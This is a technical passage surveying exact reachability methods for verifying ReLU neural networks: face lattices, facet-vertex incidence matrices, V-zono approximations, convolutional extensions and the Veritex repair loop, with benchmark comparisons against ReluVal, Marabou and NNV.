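The face-lattice method appears 110 times faster than ReluVal on property 2 because the program reused the output sets from property 1, which has the same input set. Its time of 255 seconds covers only the new safety check. Computing the sets again would have brought the total to roughly 31,500 seconds, more than ReluVal's 28,019.

For the two properties together, the face-lattice method took 31,567 seconds and ReluVal took 28,486, so reuse accounts for the whole advantage in total time. NNV's time of 370 seconds on property 2 also depends on reuse and covers only the 14 networks it had finished on property 1.

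The totals hide large differences between networks. Three networks account for 98% of ReluVal's time on property 2:

| Network | Verdict | ReluVal (s) | Face lattice, reusing sets (s) | Face lattice, including property 1 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | Safe | 6,166 | 5 | 620 |
| N₄,₂ | Safe | 7,842 | 7 | 933 |
| N₅,₃ | Unsafe | 13,524 | 2 | 234 |

On these networks, the face-lattice method would have been much faster even without reuse. But ReluVal was faster on 33 of the 45 networks even when the face-lattice method reused its sets. Most networks violate property 2, and ReluVal often found a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second.

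(The detailed results list N₁,₅ as safe according to ReluVal, with the same time as N₁,₈, 387.48 seconds. This is probably a copying error, because ReluVal's total of 39 unsafe networks is only possible if N₁,₅ is unsafe.)

The face-lattice method also found that the inputs violating property 2 on N₁,₂ form a union of 104 polytopes, from a total of 45,606 linear regions.

### Settings and choice of tools

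ReluVal and Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode both ran with default settings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between networks and that these tools may not have performed at their best. On property 4, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode took three times as long as ordinary Marabou, even though it had eight processors. Better settings might have changed that result and shortened ReluVal's three longest runs on property 2.

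Reluplex and ordinary Marabou had the opposite disadvantage because they ran without parallel processing. With a perfect eightfold speedup, both would still have been slower than the face-lattice method on properties 3 and 4, but by a factor of about four to seven instead of 29 to 56.

The comparison also covers only tools available by about 2019. It leaves out nnenum, the faster star-set tool from 2020, and the later branch-and-bound verifiers, so it doesn't show how vertex methods compare with the best alternatives.

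### Larger networks with fewer inputs

A second set of tests used seven networks with two or three inputs and up to 3,822 neurons. Three, N₂ to N₄, approximate mathematical functions. The other four, N₁₁ to N₁₄, represent repeated steps of a controller and the system it controls. These names are unrelated to the ACAS Xu numbering. Yang and colleagues checked each network against an artificial unsafe set, with a limit of ten hours. They left out ReluVal because they couldn't get it to work on these networks.

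| Network | Inputs | Layers | Neurons | Output sets | Face lattice (s) | Marabou, divide and conquer (s) | NNV (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₂ | 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 25 | 36 | 635 |
| N₃ | 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 8 | 15 | 53 |
| N₄ | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 803 | 157 | Timed out |
| N₁₁ | 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 | Timed out | 1,824 |
| N₁₂ | 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 | Timed out | 1,690 |
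| N₁₃ | 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 | Timed out | Timed out |
| N₁₄ | 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 | Timed out | Timed out |

On N₄, the face-lattice method computed 192,709 sets. Marabou, which only had to return a verdict, was five times faster. On the deeper networks, Marabou finished none of the four cases.

The set counts for N₂ to N₄ are probably higher than the true numbers of linear regions, because they include pieces created by the initial cuts into 1,024 parts. These cuts add at least 1,023 pieces, so N₃, with a count of 4,339 sets, has at most 3,316 linear regions on its input set.

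The deeper networks all have three inputs, so comparing them shows how extra neurons affect the running time. N₁₁ and N₁₂ produced the same number of sets, but N₁₂ has 61% more neurons and took 86% longer. N₁₄ has the most neurons, yet it took less time than N₁₃ because it produced about half as many sets. Across all four networks, the time per set was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, at 12 to 16 microseconds per neuron.

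## 2021: replacing the face lattice with a facet-vertex incidence matrix

Most of the new faces that a split adds to a face lattice are used only to find edges in later splits. *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) replaces the lattice with just the vertices and the facet-vertex incidence matrix.

The difference in size grows quickly with the number of inputs. The table compares the two records for a box, counting only containments between faces of neighbouring dimensions.

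| Inputs | Non-empty faces in the lattice | Containments in the lattice | Size of the matrix | Entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| 5 | 243 | 810 | 10 × 32 | 320 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 118,098 | 18 × 512 | 9,216 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 393,660 | 20 × 1,024 | 20,480 |

Each matrix entry is also just one bit, while a lattice stores an identifier for each face and a link for each containment.

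### Why the matrix is enough

The matrix determines the whole face lattice, because a rule from Henk and colleagues recovers the faces from the vertices of each facet. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the matrix as a complete encoding of a polytope's combinatorial structure.

The matrix records which vertices lie on each facet, while the vertex coordinates determine the polytope's shape. A cube and a long, thin box, for example, have the same matrix but different coordinates. As with the lattice, an affine layer changes only the coordinates, even if it flattens the polytope.

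In *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, Masden (2022) proved a similar result for all the linear regions of a network together. The positions of all the vertices, with their signs at each neuron, determine the faces of every dimension.

### The split as matrix operations

Suppose a d-dimensional polytope has the incidence matrix F, and a neuron has the incoming value zⱼ at vertex j. If some of these values are positive and others negative, the program can split the polytope in five steps:

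1. Label each column positive, negative or zero, according to the sign of zⱼ.
2. Find the edges that join a positive vertex to a negative one.
3. Add a new vertex on each of these edges, at the point where the incoming value is zero. Its column has a 1 wherever both ends of the edge have a 1.
4. Add a row for the cut, which is a facet of both pieces. It has a 1 for every new vertex and every zero vertex.
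5. Give the positive piece the positive, zero and new columns, and give the negative piece the negative, zero and new columns. In the positive piece, drop every old row that has no 1 in a positive column. Do the same in the negative piece with the negative columns.

Step 3 works because a point between the ends of an edge lies on a facet only if the whole edge does. The inequality that defines the facet holds at both ends, so it can hold with equality between them only if it holds with equality at both.

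The rule in step 5 removes the rows that no longer describe facets. If an old facet has a positive vertex, the part of it on the positive side still has dimension d − 1, so it is a facet of the positive piece. If it has no positive vertex, it meets the positive piece only along the cut or not at all. In the first case its row is redundant, because the cut's row has a 1 in every column where the old facet's row does. In the second case its row is empty.

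The double description method takes much the same step each time it adds an inequality, but it keeps only one of the two pieces, while a reachability program needs both.

### Cutting a corner off a cube

Take the cube whose coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ range from 0 to 1, and name each vertex by its coordinates, so that 110 is the point (1, 1, 0). The incidence matrix is:

| Facet | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
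|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the neuron's incoming value be z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5. It equals 0.5 at vertex 111 and is negative at the other seven.

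Vertex 111 shares two facets with each of 110, 101 and 011, one facet with each of 100, 010 and 001, and none with 000. In three dimensions, two vertices form an edge exactly when they share at least two facets, so the boundary crosses three edges. The incoming value falls from 0.5 to −0.5 along each of these edges, so the new vertices are the midpoints: a = (1, 1, 0.5), b = (1, 0.5, 1) and c = (0.5, 1, 1).

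Columns 111 and 110 both have a 1 in rows x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so a lies on these two facets and on the cut. The same calculation for b and c completes the positive piece. Its rows for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 are empty, so the program drops them:

| Facet | 111 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

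This is the matrix of a tetrahedron. The negative piece's matrix keeps all six old rows and gains a seventh for the cut. The piece has seven old vertices and three new ones, so its matrix is 7 × 10.

The program can now process the next neuron. Vertices a and b form an edge because they share the facet x₁ = 1 and the cut, though the program never recorded that edge. The split added three columns and one row to the matrix, while a face lattice would have needed seven new faces (three vertices, three edges and a triangle).

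### Finding the edges

In any dimension, two vertices form an edge if and only if no third vertex lies on all the facets they share. This applies the rule for recovering faces to a pair of vertices. The shared facets intersect in the smallest face that contains both vertices, and that face is an edge if it has no other vertices.

The edge test can also be written as a matrix product. Let s be the column vector with a 1 for each facet that contains both vertices and a 0 elsewhere. Then sᵀF gives the number of those facets that each vertex of the polytope lies on. The two vertices form an edge if no other vertex lies on all of those facets.

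A program can skip this test for any pair of vertices that shares fewer than d − 1 facets, because every edge of a d-dimensional polytope lies on at least that many. If F₊ and F₋ contain the columns of F for the positive and negative vertices, the product F₊ᵀF₋ gives the number of facets that each positive-negative pair shares. When a cut divides a five-dimensional box into two halves, only 16 of the 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs share the required four facets.

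For many polytopes, the number of facets two vertices share is enough to tell whether an edge joins them. A d-dimensional polytope is simple if every vertex lies on exactly d facets, as in a box. Each additional facet through a simple vertex lowers the dimension of the intersection by one, so any d − 1 of the facets at that vertex meet in an edge. Two vertices that share d − 1 facets must therefore be the ends of that edge.

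A simple polytope stays simple when a cut avoids its existing vertices. Each new vertex lies on d facets, the d − 1 that contain its edge and the one created by the cut, and the old vertices keep the facets they had. So if the input set is a box and no activation boundary passes through an existing vertex, every region is simple and counting shared facets is correct at every split.

A global method can replace the separate matrices with one list of signs, called a sign vector, for each vertex. A zero in the vector marks an activation boundary that the vertex lies on, much like a 1 in the incidence matrix. Berzins uses sign vectors to subdivide edges with standard tensor operations on a graphics processor. This takes seconds for millions of cells on a consumer machine. Without incidence matrices or sign vectors, a program would have to find edges another way, such as by solving an optimisation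 problem.

### Where counting shared facets fails

The join of two squares is a five-dimensional polytope on which the count gives wrong edges. To build it, place two squares in five-dimensional space so that their planes neither meet nor share a direction, and take the convex hull. One choice of corners is

A: (±1, ±1, 0, 0, 0) and B: (0, 0, ±1, ±1, 1).

The join has eight vertices and eight facets. Each facet contains all of one square and one side of the other, so four facets contain all of A and four contain all of B.

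The opposite corners (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0) of square A both lie on the four facets that contain all of A. Since d − 1 is also four, the count accepts them as an edge, but the line between them is a diagonal of the square. The general test rejects the pair because the other two corners of A lie on the same four facets.

| Pair of vertices | Number of pairs | Shared facets | Edge? |
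|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring corners of one square | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Opposite corners of one square | 4 | 4 | No |
| One corner from each square | 16 | 4 | Yes |

A program that accepts every pair of vertices sharing at least four facets finds all the real edges and also the four diagonals. If the neuron's incoming value is 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, the activation boundary cuts two sides of square A, at (−0.75, 1) and (0.25, −1) in the first two coordinates. The false edges add two more points, (−1/6, −1/6) and (−0.5, 0.5), which lie on the segment between the first two. The convex hull doesn't change, so the bounds and the reachable set are still exact, but the program stores points that are not vertices. If it later switches to the general test, these extra points can make it reject a real edge.

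Accepting only pairs of corners that share exactly four facets is a worse error. Neighbouring corners of a square share five, so the program misses those edges and never finds (−0.75, 1) or (0.25, −1). Both pieces are then too small, and the program could report an unsafe network as safe.

Yang and colleagues don't specify an edge test when they describe the matrix in their repair paper. The choice of test makes no difference if every region is simple. The general test is also correct for non-simple polytopes, provided the list contains only true vertices.

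### Boundaries that pass through vertices

A boundary can pass through existing vertices without causing trouble for the matrix split itself, because step 4 puts every zero vertex in the cut. Take the cube again, with the incoming value x₁ − x₂. It is zero at 000, 110, 001 and 111, positive at 100 and 101, and negative at 010 and 011. No edge joins a positive vertex to a negative one, so there are no new vertices. The matrix split still gives the correct positive piece:

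| Facet | 000 | 100 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The piece is a triangular prism. The program drops the row for x₁ = 0 because its only remaining 1s are for 000 and 001, and neither vertex is positive. This facet of the cube meets the prism only along an edge. If the program dropped only empty rows, the row for x₁ = 0 would remain, and such rows can raise the number of shared facets enough to create false edges in higher dimensions.

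Zero vertices can also make a region non-simple. If the incoming value is x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the boundary passes through 000, with two of that vertex's edges on the positive side and one on the negative side. In the positive piece, 000 lies on its original three facets and on the cut, so four facets meet there instead of three. Counting shared facets still finds the right edges in three or four dimensions, but in five or more the program must use the general test.

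### Rounding and the meaning of zero

In *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the exact analysis in their tool Veritex as sound and complete, but floating-point rounding can give a vertex the wrong label.

For example, the incoming value x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 is zero at (0.1, 0.2), but standard double precision gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Without a tolerance, the program labels the vertex positive. If the neighbouring vertices are negative, it then splits off a sliver that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic. Each sliver takes about as much work in later layers as a real region.

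Rounding can also produce labels that no hyperplane could produce. Suppose a square facet lies very close to the activation boundary, and rounding causes its corners to be labeled positive, negative, positive and negative in order. The program then finds a crossing on all four sides, although a straight line can cross the outline of a square at most twice. The resulting matrix doesn't describe any polytope, and later edge tests can give wrong results.

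A tolerance avoids many of these cases by treating every value between −ε and ε as zero, but it introduces a small error. If a neuron's incoming value never exceeds ε on a region, the program sets its output to zero, which is wrong by at most ε. If later layers multiply any change by at most K, this neuron's error shifts the final output by at most Kε, which is 10⁻⁶ for ε = 10⁻⁹ and K = 1,000. A verdict with a smaller margin is uncertain, and errors from several neurons can add up.

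Exact fractions would remove the need for a tolerance, because floating-point weights are fractions and every new vertex comes from ordinary arithmetic on them. However, the numerators and denominators grow with each layer and cut. The result would also describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations and can give slightly different outputs.

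Such errors can also make other complete verifiers give wrong results. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs to trained image classifiers that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks in which rounding hides violations from a complete verifier. Very large weights make this possible. In double precision, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0 instead of 1, so a verifier could treat an active neuron as inactive. These attacks targeted a verifier based on optimisation, but a vertex method that computes signs in floating point can lose a small term in the same way.

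### Running times and the Veritex software

Yang and colleagues later timed the incidence-matrix method while repairing unsafe networks, which required re-verifying each network after every round of retraining. They used a ten-core computer with 128 GB of memory. The table gives the total time for all reachability computations in one repair, and the time per round is that total divided by the number of rounds.

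| | HorizontalCAS | Rocket lander |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Collision avoidance | Landing a simulated rocket on a barge |
| Inputs | 5 | 9 |
| ReLU neurons | 300 | 100 |
| Safety properties | 3 | 2 |
| Total time (s) | 3.4 to 56.8 | 740 to 3,353 |
| Approximate time per round (s) | 1 to 4 | 250 to 1,500 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 4.9 to 5.2 | 36 to 49 |

The rocket networks have a third as many neurons, yet each round took roughly 60 to 1,500 times as long. The extra inputs make every set larger from the start, but they may not explain the whole gap, because the weights and the sizes of the input sets also differ.

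These tests don't include the face lattice, so they don't show how much time the matrix saved. For a rough comparison, the documentation for Veritex by Shaddadi gives an estimated time of about two minutes for all the verification cases in the tool's 2023 paper, while the face-lattice program took nine hours for its 180 ACAS Xu cases in 2020. The matrix probably explains only part of the improvement, because the hardware and possibly the set of cases were different, and Veritex can also use over-approximation.

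Veritex, which is written in Python, includes both the incidence matrix and the face lattice. The user chooses between them when defining a safety property, with "FVIM" for the matrix or "Flattice" for the lattice. Yang's (2022) dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, also uses both.

The tool reads networks in the ONNX and PyTorch formats and safety properties in VNN-LIB, a standard format for verification problems. It can compute the exact reachable set and the whole unsafe input region, plot sets in two or three dimensions, and retrain unsafe networks. Several worker processes share the list of sets, and the installation instructions tell users to limit the numerical libraries in each process to one thread.

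Memory is still a constraint. The documentation lists at least 32 GB for reproducing most of the published results and a 384 GB cloud machine for the full set, which includes two especially demanding repairs. The developers report testing the package only with Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023.

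## 2021: convolutional networks and approximations that reduce the number of sets

The incidence matrix makes each set smaller but doesn't reduce the number of sets. In 2021, the same group also looked for ways to process fewer sets. For image classifiers, they discarded some of the pieces that splits create, which saves a lot of time but can miss violations. For controllers, they discarded only the sets that a quick outer approximation showed to have no violations.

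### Convolution and batch normalisation

Yang and colleagues extended the face-lattice method to convolutional networks, a standard type of network for classifying images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image. Each output is a weighted sum of the values under the grid, plus a bias, so the layer is an affine map Wx + b. Most entries of W are zero, and the same few weights recur in every row. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. Both numbers are constant after training, so this step is affine too.

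The program therefore handles both layers by mapping the vertices, without changing the face lattice. It doesn't have to write out W, because it can pass the vertices through the layer as a batch of images. A convolution often has more outputs than inputs, but no affine map can raise the dimension of a polytope. A three-dimensional set stays at most three-dimensional even when each vertex has thousands of coordinates.

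### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by replacing each small block of values with the largest one. Yang and colleagues treat the most common case, 2-by-2 blocks that don't overlap. For a block with the values x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, the layer outputs x₁ wherever x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ x₃ and x₁ ≥ x₄, and similarly for the other three. Each pair of values has a boundary, xᵢ = xⱼ, so up to six boundaries can pass through a set.

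The program tests and splits sets as it does for a ReLU, but uses xᵢ − xⱼ instead of the neuron's incoming value. In each part, it then deletes the coordinate of the smaller value, whereas for a ReLU it sets a coordinate to zero. The value left after three comparisons is the block's output.

Each comparison can double the number of sets, so the three comparisons in a block can turn one set into 2³ = 8 sets, and a layer with n blocks can turn it into 2³ⁿ. A block can produce more than four sets, even though it has only four entries, because the comparisons can split the region where one entry is the largest into several pieces.

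For example, let two inputs a and b range from 0 to 1, and let a block contain the values a, b, 0.5 and 0.2. The program first splits the input square along a = b. It then splits the part where a is larger along a = 0.5, and the part where b is larger along b = 0.5. The value 0.2 is never the maximum, so it causes no further split. The result is four pieces, although the block computes only three different functions: a, b and the constant 0.5. The maximum is 0.5 on the square where a and b are both at most 0.5, and the first split cut that square into two triangles. The reachable set is still exact, but every later layer processes one more set than necessary.

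### Why the tests change one pixel

CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If all the inputs could vary, the input box would have 2³⁰⁷² vertices. Yang and colleagues vary only the three colour values of one pixel, each by up to ε in either direction. The input set is then a three-dimensional box with eight vertices, regardless of the image's size. Varying two pixels would give 64 vertices, and varying ten would give more than a billion.

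A single pixel also affects few neurons in the first layer. If that layer slides a 3-by-3 grid one pixel at a time, the changed pixel influences at most nine positions in each output channel. The layer's other neurons have the same value at all eight vertices, so they never cause a split. The affected area widens from layer to layer.

A proof of safety for such a box covers only changes to that pixel, so it doesn't rule out a misclassification when two pixels change together.

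### Keeping only some of the pieces

Even a three-dimensional box can produce millions of sets in a deep network. Yang and colleagues therefore added a fast mode that splits fully only at the most influential neurons. The program ranks the neurons in each layer by the gradient of the output with respect to their input, which measures how strongly a small change in that input affects the output. A "relaxation factor" sets the fraction of neurons to select. A factor of 1 selects every neuron and gives the exact reachable set.

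At a selected neuron, the program splits the set as usual and keeps both parts. At any other neuron whose boundary passes through the set, it splits the set but keeps only the part with more vertices. In a max-pooling layer, it discards the part where an unselected value is larger. If neither value is selected, it keeps the part with more vertices.

The program counts vertices because a part with more of them is likely to carry more geometric information. However, the count is only a rough guide to size. If a boundary separates a small part with many vertices from a large part with few, the program discards most of the set.

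Each set that the fast mode keeps is an exact piece of the input set, paired with its exact outputs. If one of these sets contains an unsafe output, the violation is real, and the program can trace it back to its inputs as before. If none does, the discarded pieces may still contain violations, so the fast mode can find violations but can't prove that a network is safe.

The savings are large. For one pixel of a CIFAR10 image, the program produced these numbers of sets:

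| Relaxation factor | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 124 (5.3 s) | 126 (5.2 s) | 143 (5.2 s) |
| 0.2 | 1,602 (8.6 s) | 6,409 (16.3 s) | 11,445 (24.2 s) |
| 0.4 | 4,109 (12.5 s) | 22,902 (37.0 s) | 44,986 (66.4 s) |
| 0.6 | 14,274 (23.7 s) | 95,929 (115.5 s) | 223,970 (268.3 s) |
| 0.8 | 22,449 (32.3 s) | 261,140 (289.5 s) | 835,045 (968.7 s) |
| 1 (exact) | 42,931 (48.7 s) | 766,849 (765.5 s) | 2,722,864 (2,930.1 s) |

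At ε = 0.10, leaving out the lowest-ranked fifth of the neurons removed 69% of the sets. The exact computation took about a millisecond per set at every ε, so its running time depended almost entirely on the number of sets. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.10 made the box 125 times as large, and the exact computation produced 63 times as many sets. With a factor of 0.01, the number of sets hardly changed.

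Yang and colleagues judged from plots of two class scores that even a factor of 0.01 reproduces the outline of the exact reachable set well. They did not measure how much of the set was missing, and an outline that looks accurate in two dimensions can still miss a small violation.

### One hundred images

Yang and colleagues tested the exact mode on 100 CIFAR10 images. They perturbed one sensitive pixel in each image and checked whether the classification could change. They compared their program with NNV, in its exact and approximate modes, and with four over-approximating methods. Deepzono encloses the outputs in a zonotope, Deeppoly bounds each neuron between linear functions, and Refinezono and Refinepoly tighten the respective approximations with extra optimisation. The time limit was one hour per image.

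In the table, each group of three numbers counts the images that the method proved safe, proved unsafe and left undecided. Times are totals for all images.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | Time (s) | ε = 0.05 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face lattice, exact | 78 / 22 / 0 | 5,241 | 35 / 65 / 0 | 7,549 |
| NNV, exact | 77 / 22 / 1 | 27,335 | 3 / 5 / 91 | 131,138 |
| NNV, approximate | 66 / 0 / 34 | 2,303 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 29,738 |
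| Deepzono | 76 / 0 / 24 | 1,552 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 2,077 |
| Refinezono | 76 / 0 / 24 | 1,754 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 2,383 |
| Deeppoly | 75 / 0 / 25 | 76,019 | 5 / 0 / 95 | 76,720 |
| Refinepoly | 77 / 0 / 23 | 146,763 | 10 / 0 / 90 | 186,558 |

(The published counts for exact NNV at ε = 0.05 add up to 99.)

At ε = 0.01, the face-lattice program was about five times as fast as exact NNV. At larger ε, exact NNV ran out of its 128 GB of memory.

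Loose bounds explain only some of the cases that the over-approximating methods left undecided, although Yang and colleagues attribute these cases mostly to them. At ε = 0.01, 22 images were unsafe, and no outer approximation can prove an unsafe image safe. Deepzono verified 76 of the 78 safe images in less than a third of the exact program's time. Looseness matters more at ε = 0.05, where the best of these methods, Refinepoly, verified only 10 of the 35 safe images.

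At ε = 0.10, the exact program found 13 images safe and 83 unsafe, and it timed out on 4. At ε = 0.15, it found 5 safe and 87 unsafe, and it timed out on 8. The over-approximating methods proved no image safe at either value. The paper's text describes the exact program as verifying all images within the time limit, but its results include timeouts at both values. The reported total time at ε = 0.15 is 22,835 seconds, which can't include the eight one-hour timeouts in full because they alone would take 28,800 seconds.

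### Comparing training methods and attacking VGG16

Reachable sets can also show how sensitive a network is when no misclassification occurs. Yang and colleagues compared four CIFAR10 networks on images that each network correctly classified as planes. For each image, they varied the most sensitive pixel with ε = 1 and measured the largest change in the top two class scores, after scaling the scores to between 0 and 1. The average change was 0.040 for a network with ordinary training, but 0.012 and 0.010 for networks trained with PGD and TRADES, two methods that train on deliberately perturbed images. Distillation, another proposed defence, reduced it only to 0.034. This agrees with earlier findings that distillation makes attacks harder to find using gradients without making the network much more robust.

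The fast mode can also construct attacks that change several pixels. The program computes the reachable sets for one pixel with ε = 1 and a relaxation factor of 0.01, and picks the perturbed image closest to a misclassification. It then varies another pixel of that image, and repeats this until the network misclassifies the image or time runs out. Because each step changes one pixel, the input box never has more than three dimensions. The search is greedy, so it can miss attacks that work only when several pixels change at once.

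Yang and colleagues attacked 400 correctly classified images on the CIFAR10 network and 200 on VGG16, a much deeper network for ImageNet photographs. Processing each pixel took about 2 seconds on the CIFAR10 network and about 25 seconds on VGG16. Changing a few pixels was usually enough to make the CIFAR10 network misclassify an image. VGG16 needed more because each pixel is a smaller part of its larger images. The VGG16 tests looked only for violations and did not compute exact reachable sets or prove any image safe.

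### V-zono: vertices with room for error

An outer approximation, by contrast, can prove safety but can't confirm a violation. Yang and colleagues list one called V-zono among the set representations in Veritex.

A V-zono consists of base vertices v₁, …, vₖ and base vectors u₁, …, uₘ. It represents all points

v + β₁u₁ + … + βₘuₘ,

where v is in the convex hull of the base vertices and each β is between −1 and 1. Equivalently, it is the convex hull of all the points vⱼ ± u₁ ± … ± uₘ, although the program never lists them. With no base vectors, a V-zono is an ordinary polytope in vertex representation. With a single base vertex, it is a zonotope.

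The bounds on neuron i take only a few sums. Writing vⱼ,ᵢ and uᵣ,ᵢ for entry i of each base vertex and base vector, they are

l = minⱼ vⱼ,ᵢ − Σᵣ |uᵣ,ᵢ| and u = maxⱼ vⱼ,ᵢ + Σᵣ |uᵣ,ᵢ|.

If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is active or inactive over the whole set, and the program applies the ReLU exactly. If l < 0 < u, the program encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines instead of splitting the set.

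Suppose the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The difference max(0, z) − λz is zero at z = 0 and rises to −λl at the left end of the interval and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The gap between the lines has to cover the larger of these two values, so it is narrowest when they are equal, which gives

λ = u/(u − l).

The gap is then −ul/(u − l). With μ equal to half of it,

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λz + 2μ, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

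The neuron's output is therefore within μ of λz + μ. To record this, the program multiplies entry i of every base vertex and base vector by λ, then adds μ to entry i of each base vertex. It also adds a new base vector with μ in position i and zeros elsewhere.

An affine layer replaces each base vertex v with Wv + b and each base vector u with Wu. The vectors are offsets, so the bias doesn't apply to them. The number of base vertices never changes, and each relaxed neuron adds one vector, so a pass through the network takes far less work than splitting at every boundary. The program doesn't need faces or edges here, because it never cuts a V-zono.

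The same approach works for other activation functions that fit between two parallel lines on an interval. Shaddadi demonstrates V-zono on networks with ReLU functions and with the smooth, S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions.

### A triangle through one layer

Suppose the incoming values (z₁, z₂) of a two-neuron layer fill the triangle with corners (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 3). Neuron 2 is always active. For neuron 1, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. The first coordinates −2, 2 and 0 become −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The new V-zono has

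- base vertices (−0.5, 1), (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3), and
- one base vector, (0.5, 0).

This is a trapezoid with corners (−1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3), and it has area 4. The layer's true outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 3), which has area 2. The trapezoid includes negative outputs for neuron 1, which no ReLU can produce.

Let the network's output y be the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The base vertices give y values of 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the base vector adds or subtracts up to 0.5, so the V-zono bounds y between 0 and 4. The true range is 1 to 3. If outputs with y ≥ 4.5 are unsafe, the V-zono proves the network safe on this triangle. An ordinary zonotope that starts from the rectangle around the triangle can't prove this, because the same relaxation then gives a range of 0 to 5.

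In general, to check an unsafe half-space a·y + c ≤ 0, the program computes the smallest value of the left side on the V-zono,

minⱼ (a·vⱼ) + c − Σᵣ |a·uᵣ|.

If this is positive, the V-zono contains no output in the half-space. When the unsafe set is an intersection of half-spaces, the V-zono only needs to miss one of them. This quick check can fail even when the V-zono misses the intersection, because the V-zono may meet each half-space in a different place. When the unsafe set is a union, the program has to rule out every set in the union.

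### Dropping safe sets in a depth-first search

The program can use the outer approximation to check the input set piece by piece. Before an exact set enters the next layer, the program forms a V-zono with the set's vertices as base vertices and sends it through all the remaining layers. If the resulting V-zono contains no unsafe outputs, the exact set can't produce any either, so the program drops it. Otherwise, the program processes one more layer exactly, which may split the set, and repeats the test on each resulting piece.

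In the triangle example, suppose outputs with y ≥ 3.5 are unsafe. The V-zono allows values up to 4, so the test is inconclusive. The program then splits the triangle along z₁ = 0. The active part has outputs 1, 3 and 3 at its vertices, and the inactive part has 1, 1 and 3. Both parts are safe, so the program drops them. If outputs with y ≥ 2.5 were unsafe, it would keep both parts and cut out the violating inputs as usual.

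Dropping sets this way doesn't affect the unsafe input region, because every dropped set contains only safe inputs. In exact arithmetic, the verdict is still sound and complete. But the program no longer computes the full reachable set, so it can't plot all the outputs or reuse its sets to check a different property.

Depth-first search uses less memory than advancing all sets together, which requires storing every set in a layer before starting on the next. The search in nnenum is depth-first, so it stores only the unprocessed pieces along the current path, and the filter often removes these before they split further.

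How much time the filter saves depends on the property. If most of the input set is far from any violation, a few V-zonos can rule out large parts of it early. If violations are common, or many outputs lie just outside the unsafe set, most tests rule nothing out, and the program still has to do the exact splitting after running them.

In the group's tests, the combined search was about five times as fast as exact analysis alone and used about half as much memory. These figures don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the search order.

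## 2021 to 2023: repairing networks with the vertices of unsafe regions

An unsafe input region shows which inputs lead to unsafe outputs, but not how to change the network's weights. Yang and colleagues therefore used the region's vertices to retrain the network in a loop that ends only when a new exact analysis finds no violations. Other researchers have used vertices to set up linear programs whose solutions satisfy the required property by construction.

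### The retraining loop

The aim is a network that satisfies every safety property and still performs above a chosen threshold. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the unsafe input region for every property. Stop if there are no violations and the network performs well enough.
2. Collect the vertices of the unsafe pieces, with their outputs.
3. Replace each unsafe output with a target just outside the unsafe set.
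4. Add the vertices and their targets to the original training data, and retrain.

Suppose the unsafe set contains the outputs with aᵢ·y + cᵢ ≤ 0 for every i. An output only has to cross one of these boundaries to become safe, so the program picks the nearest. The shortest step to boundary i is

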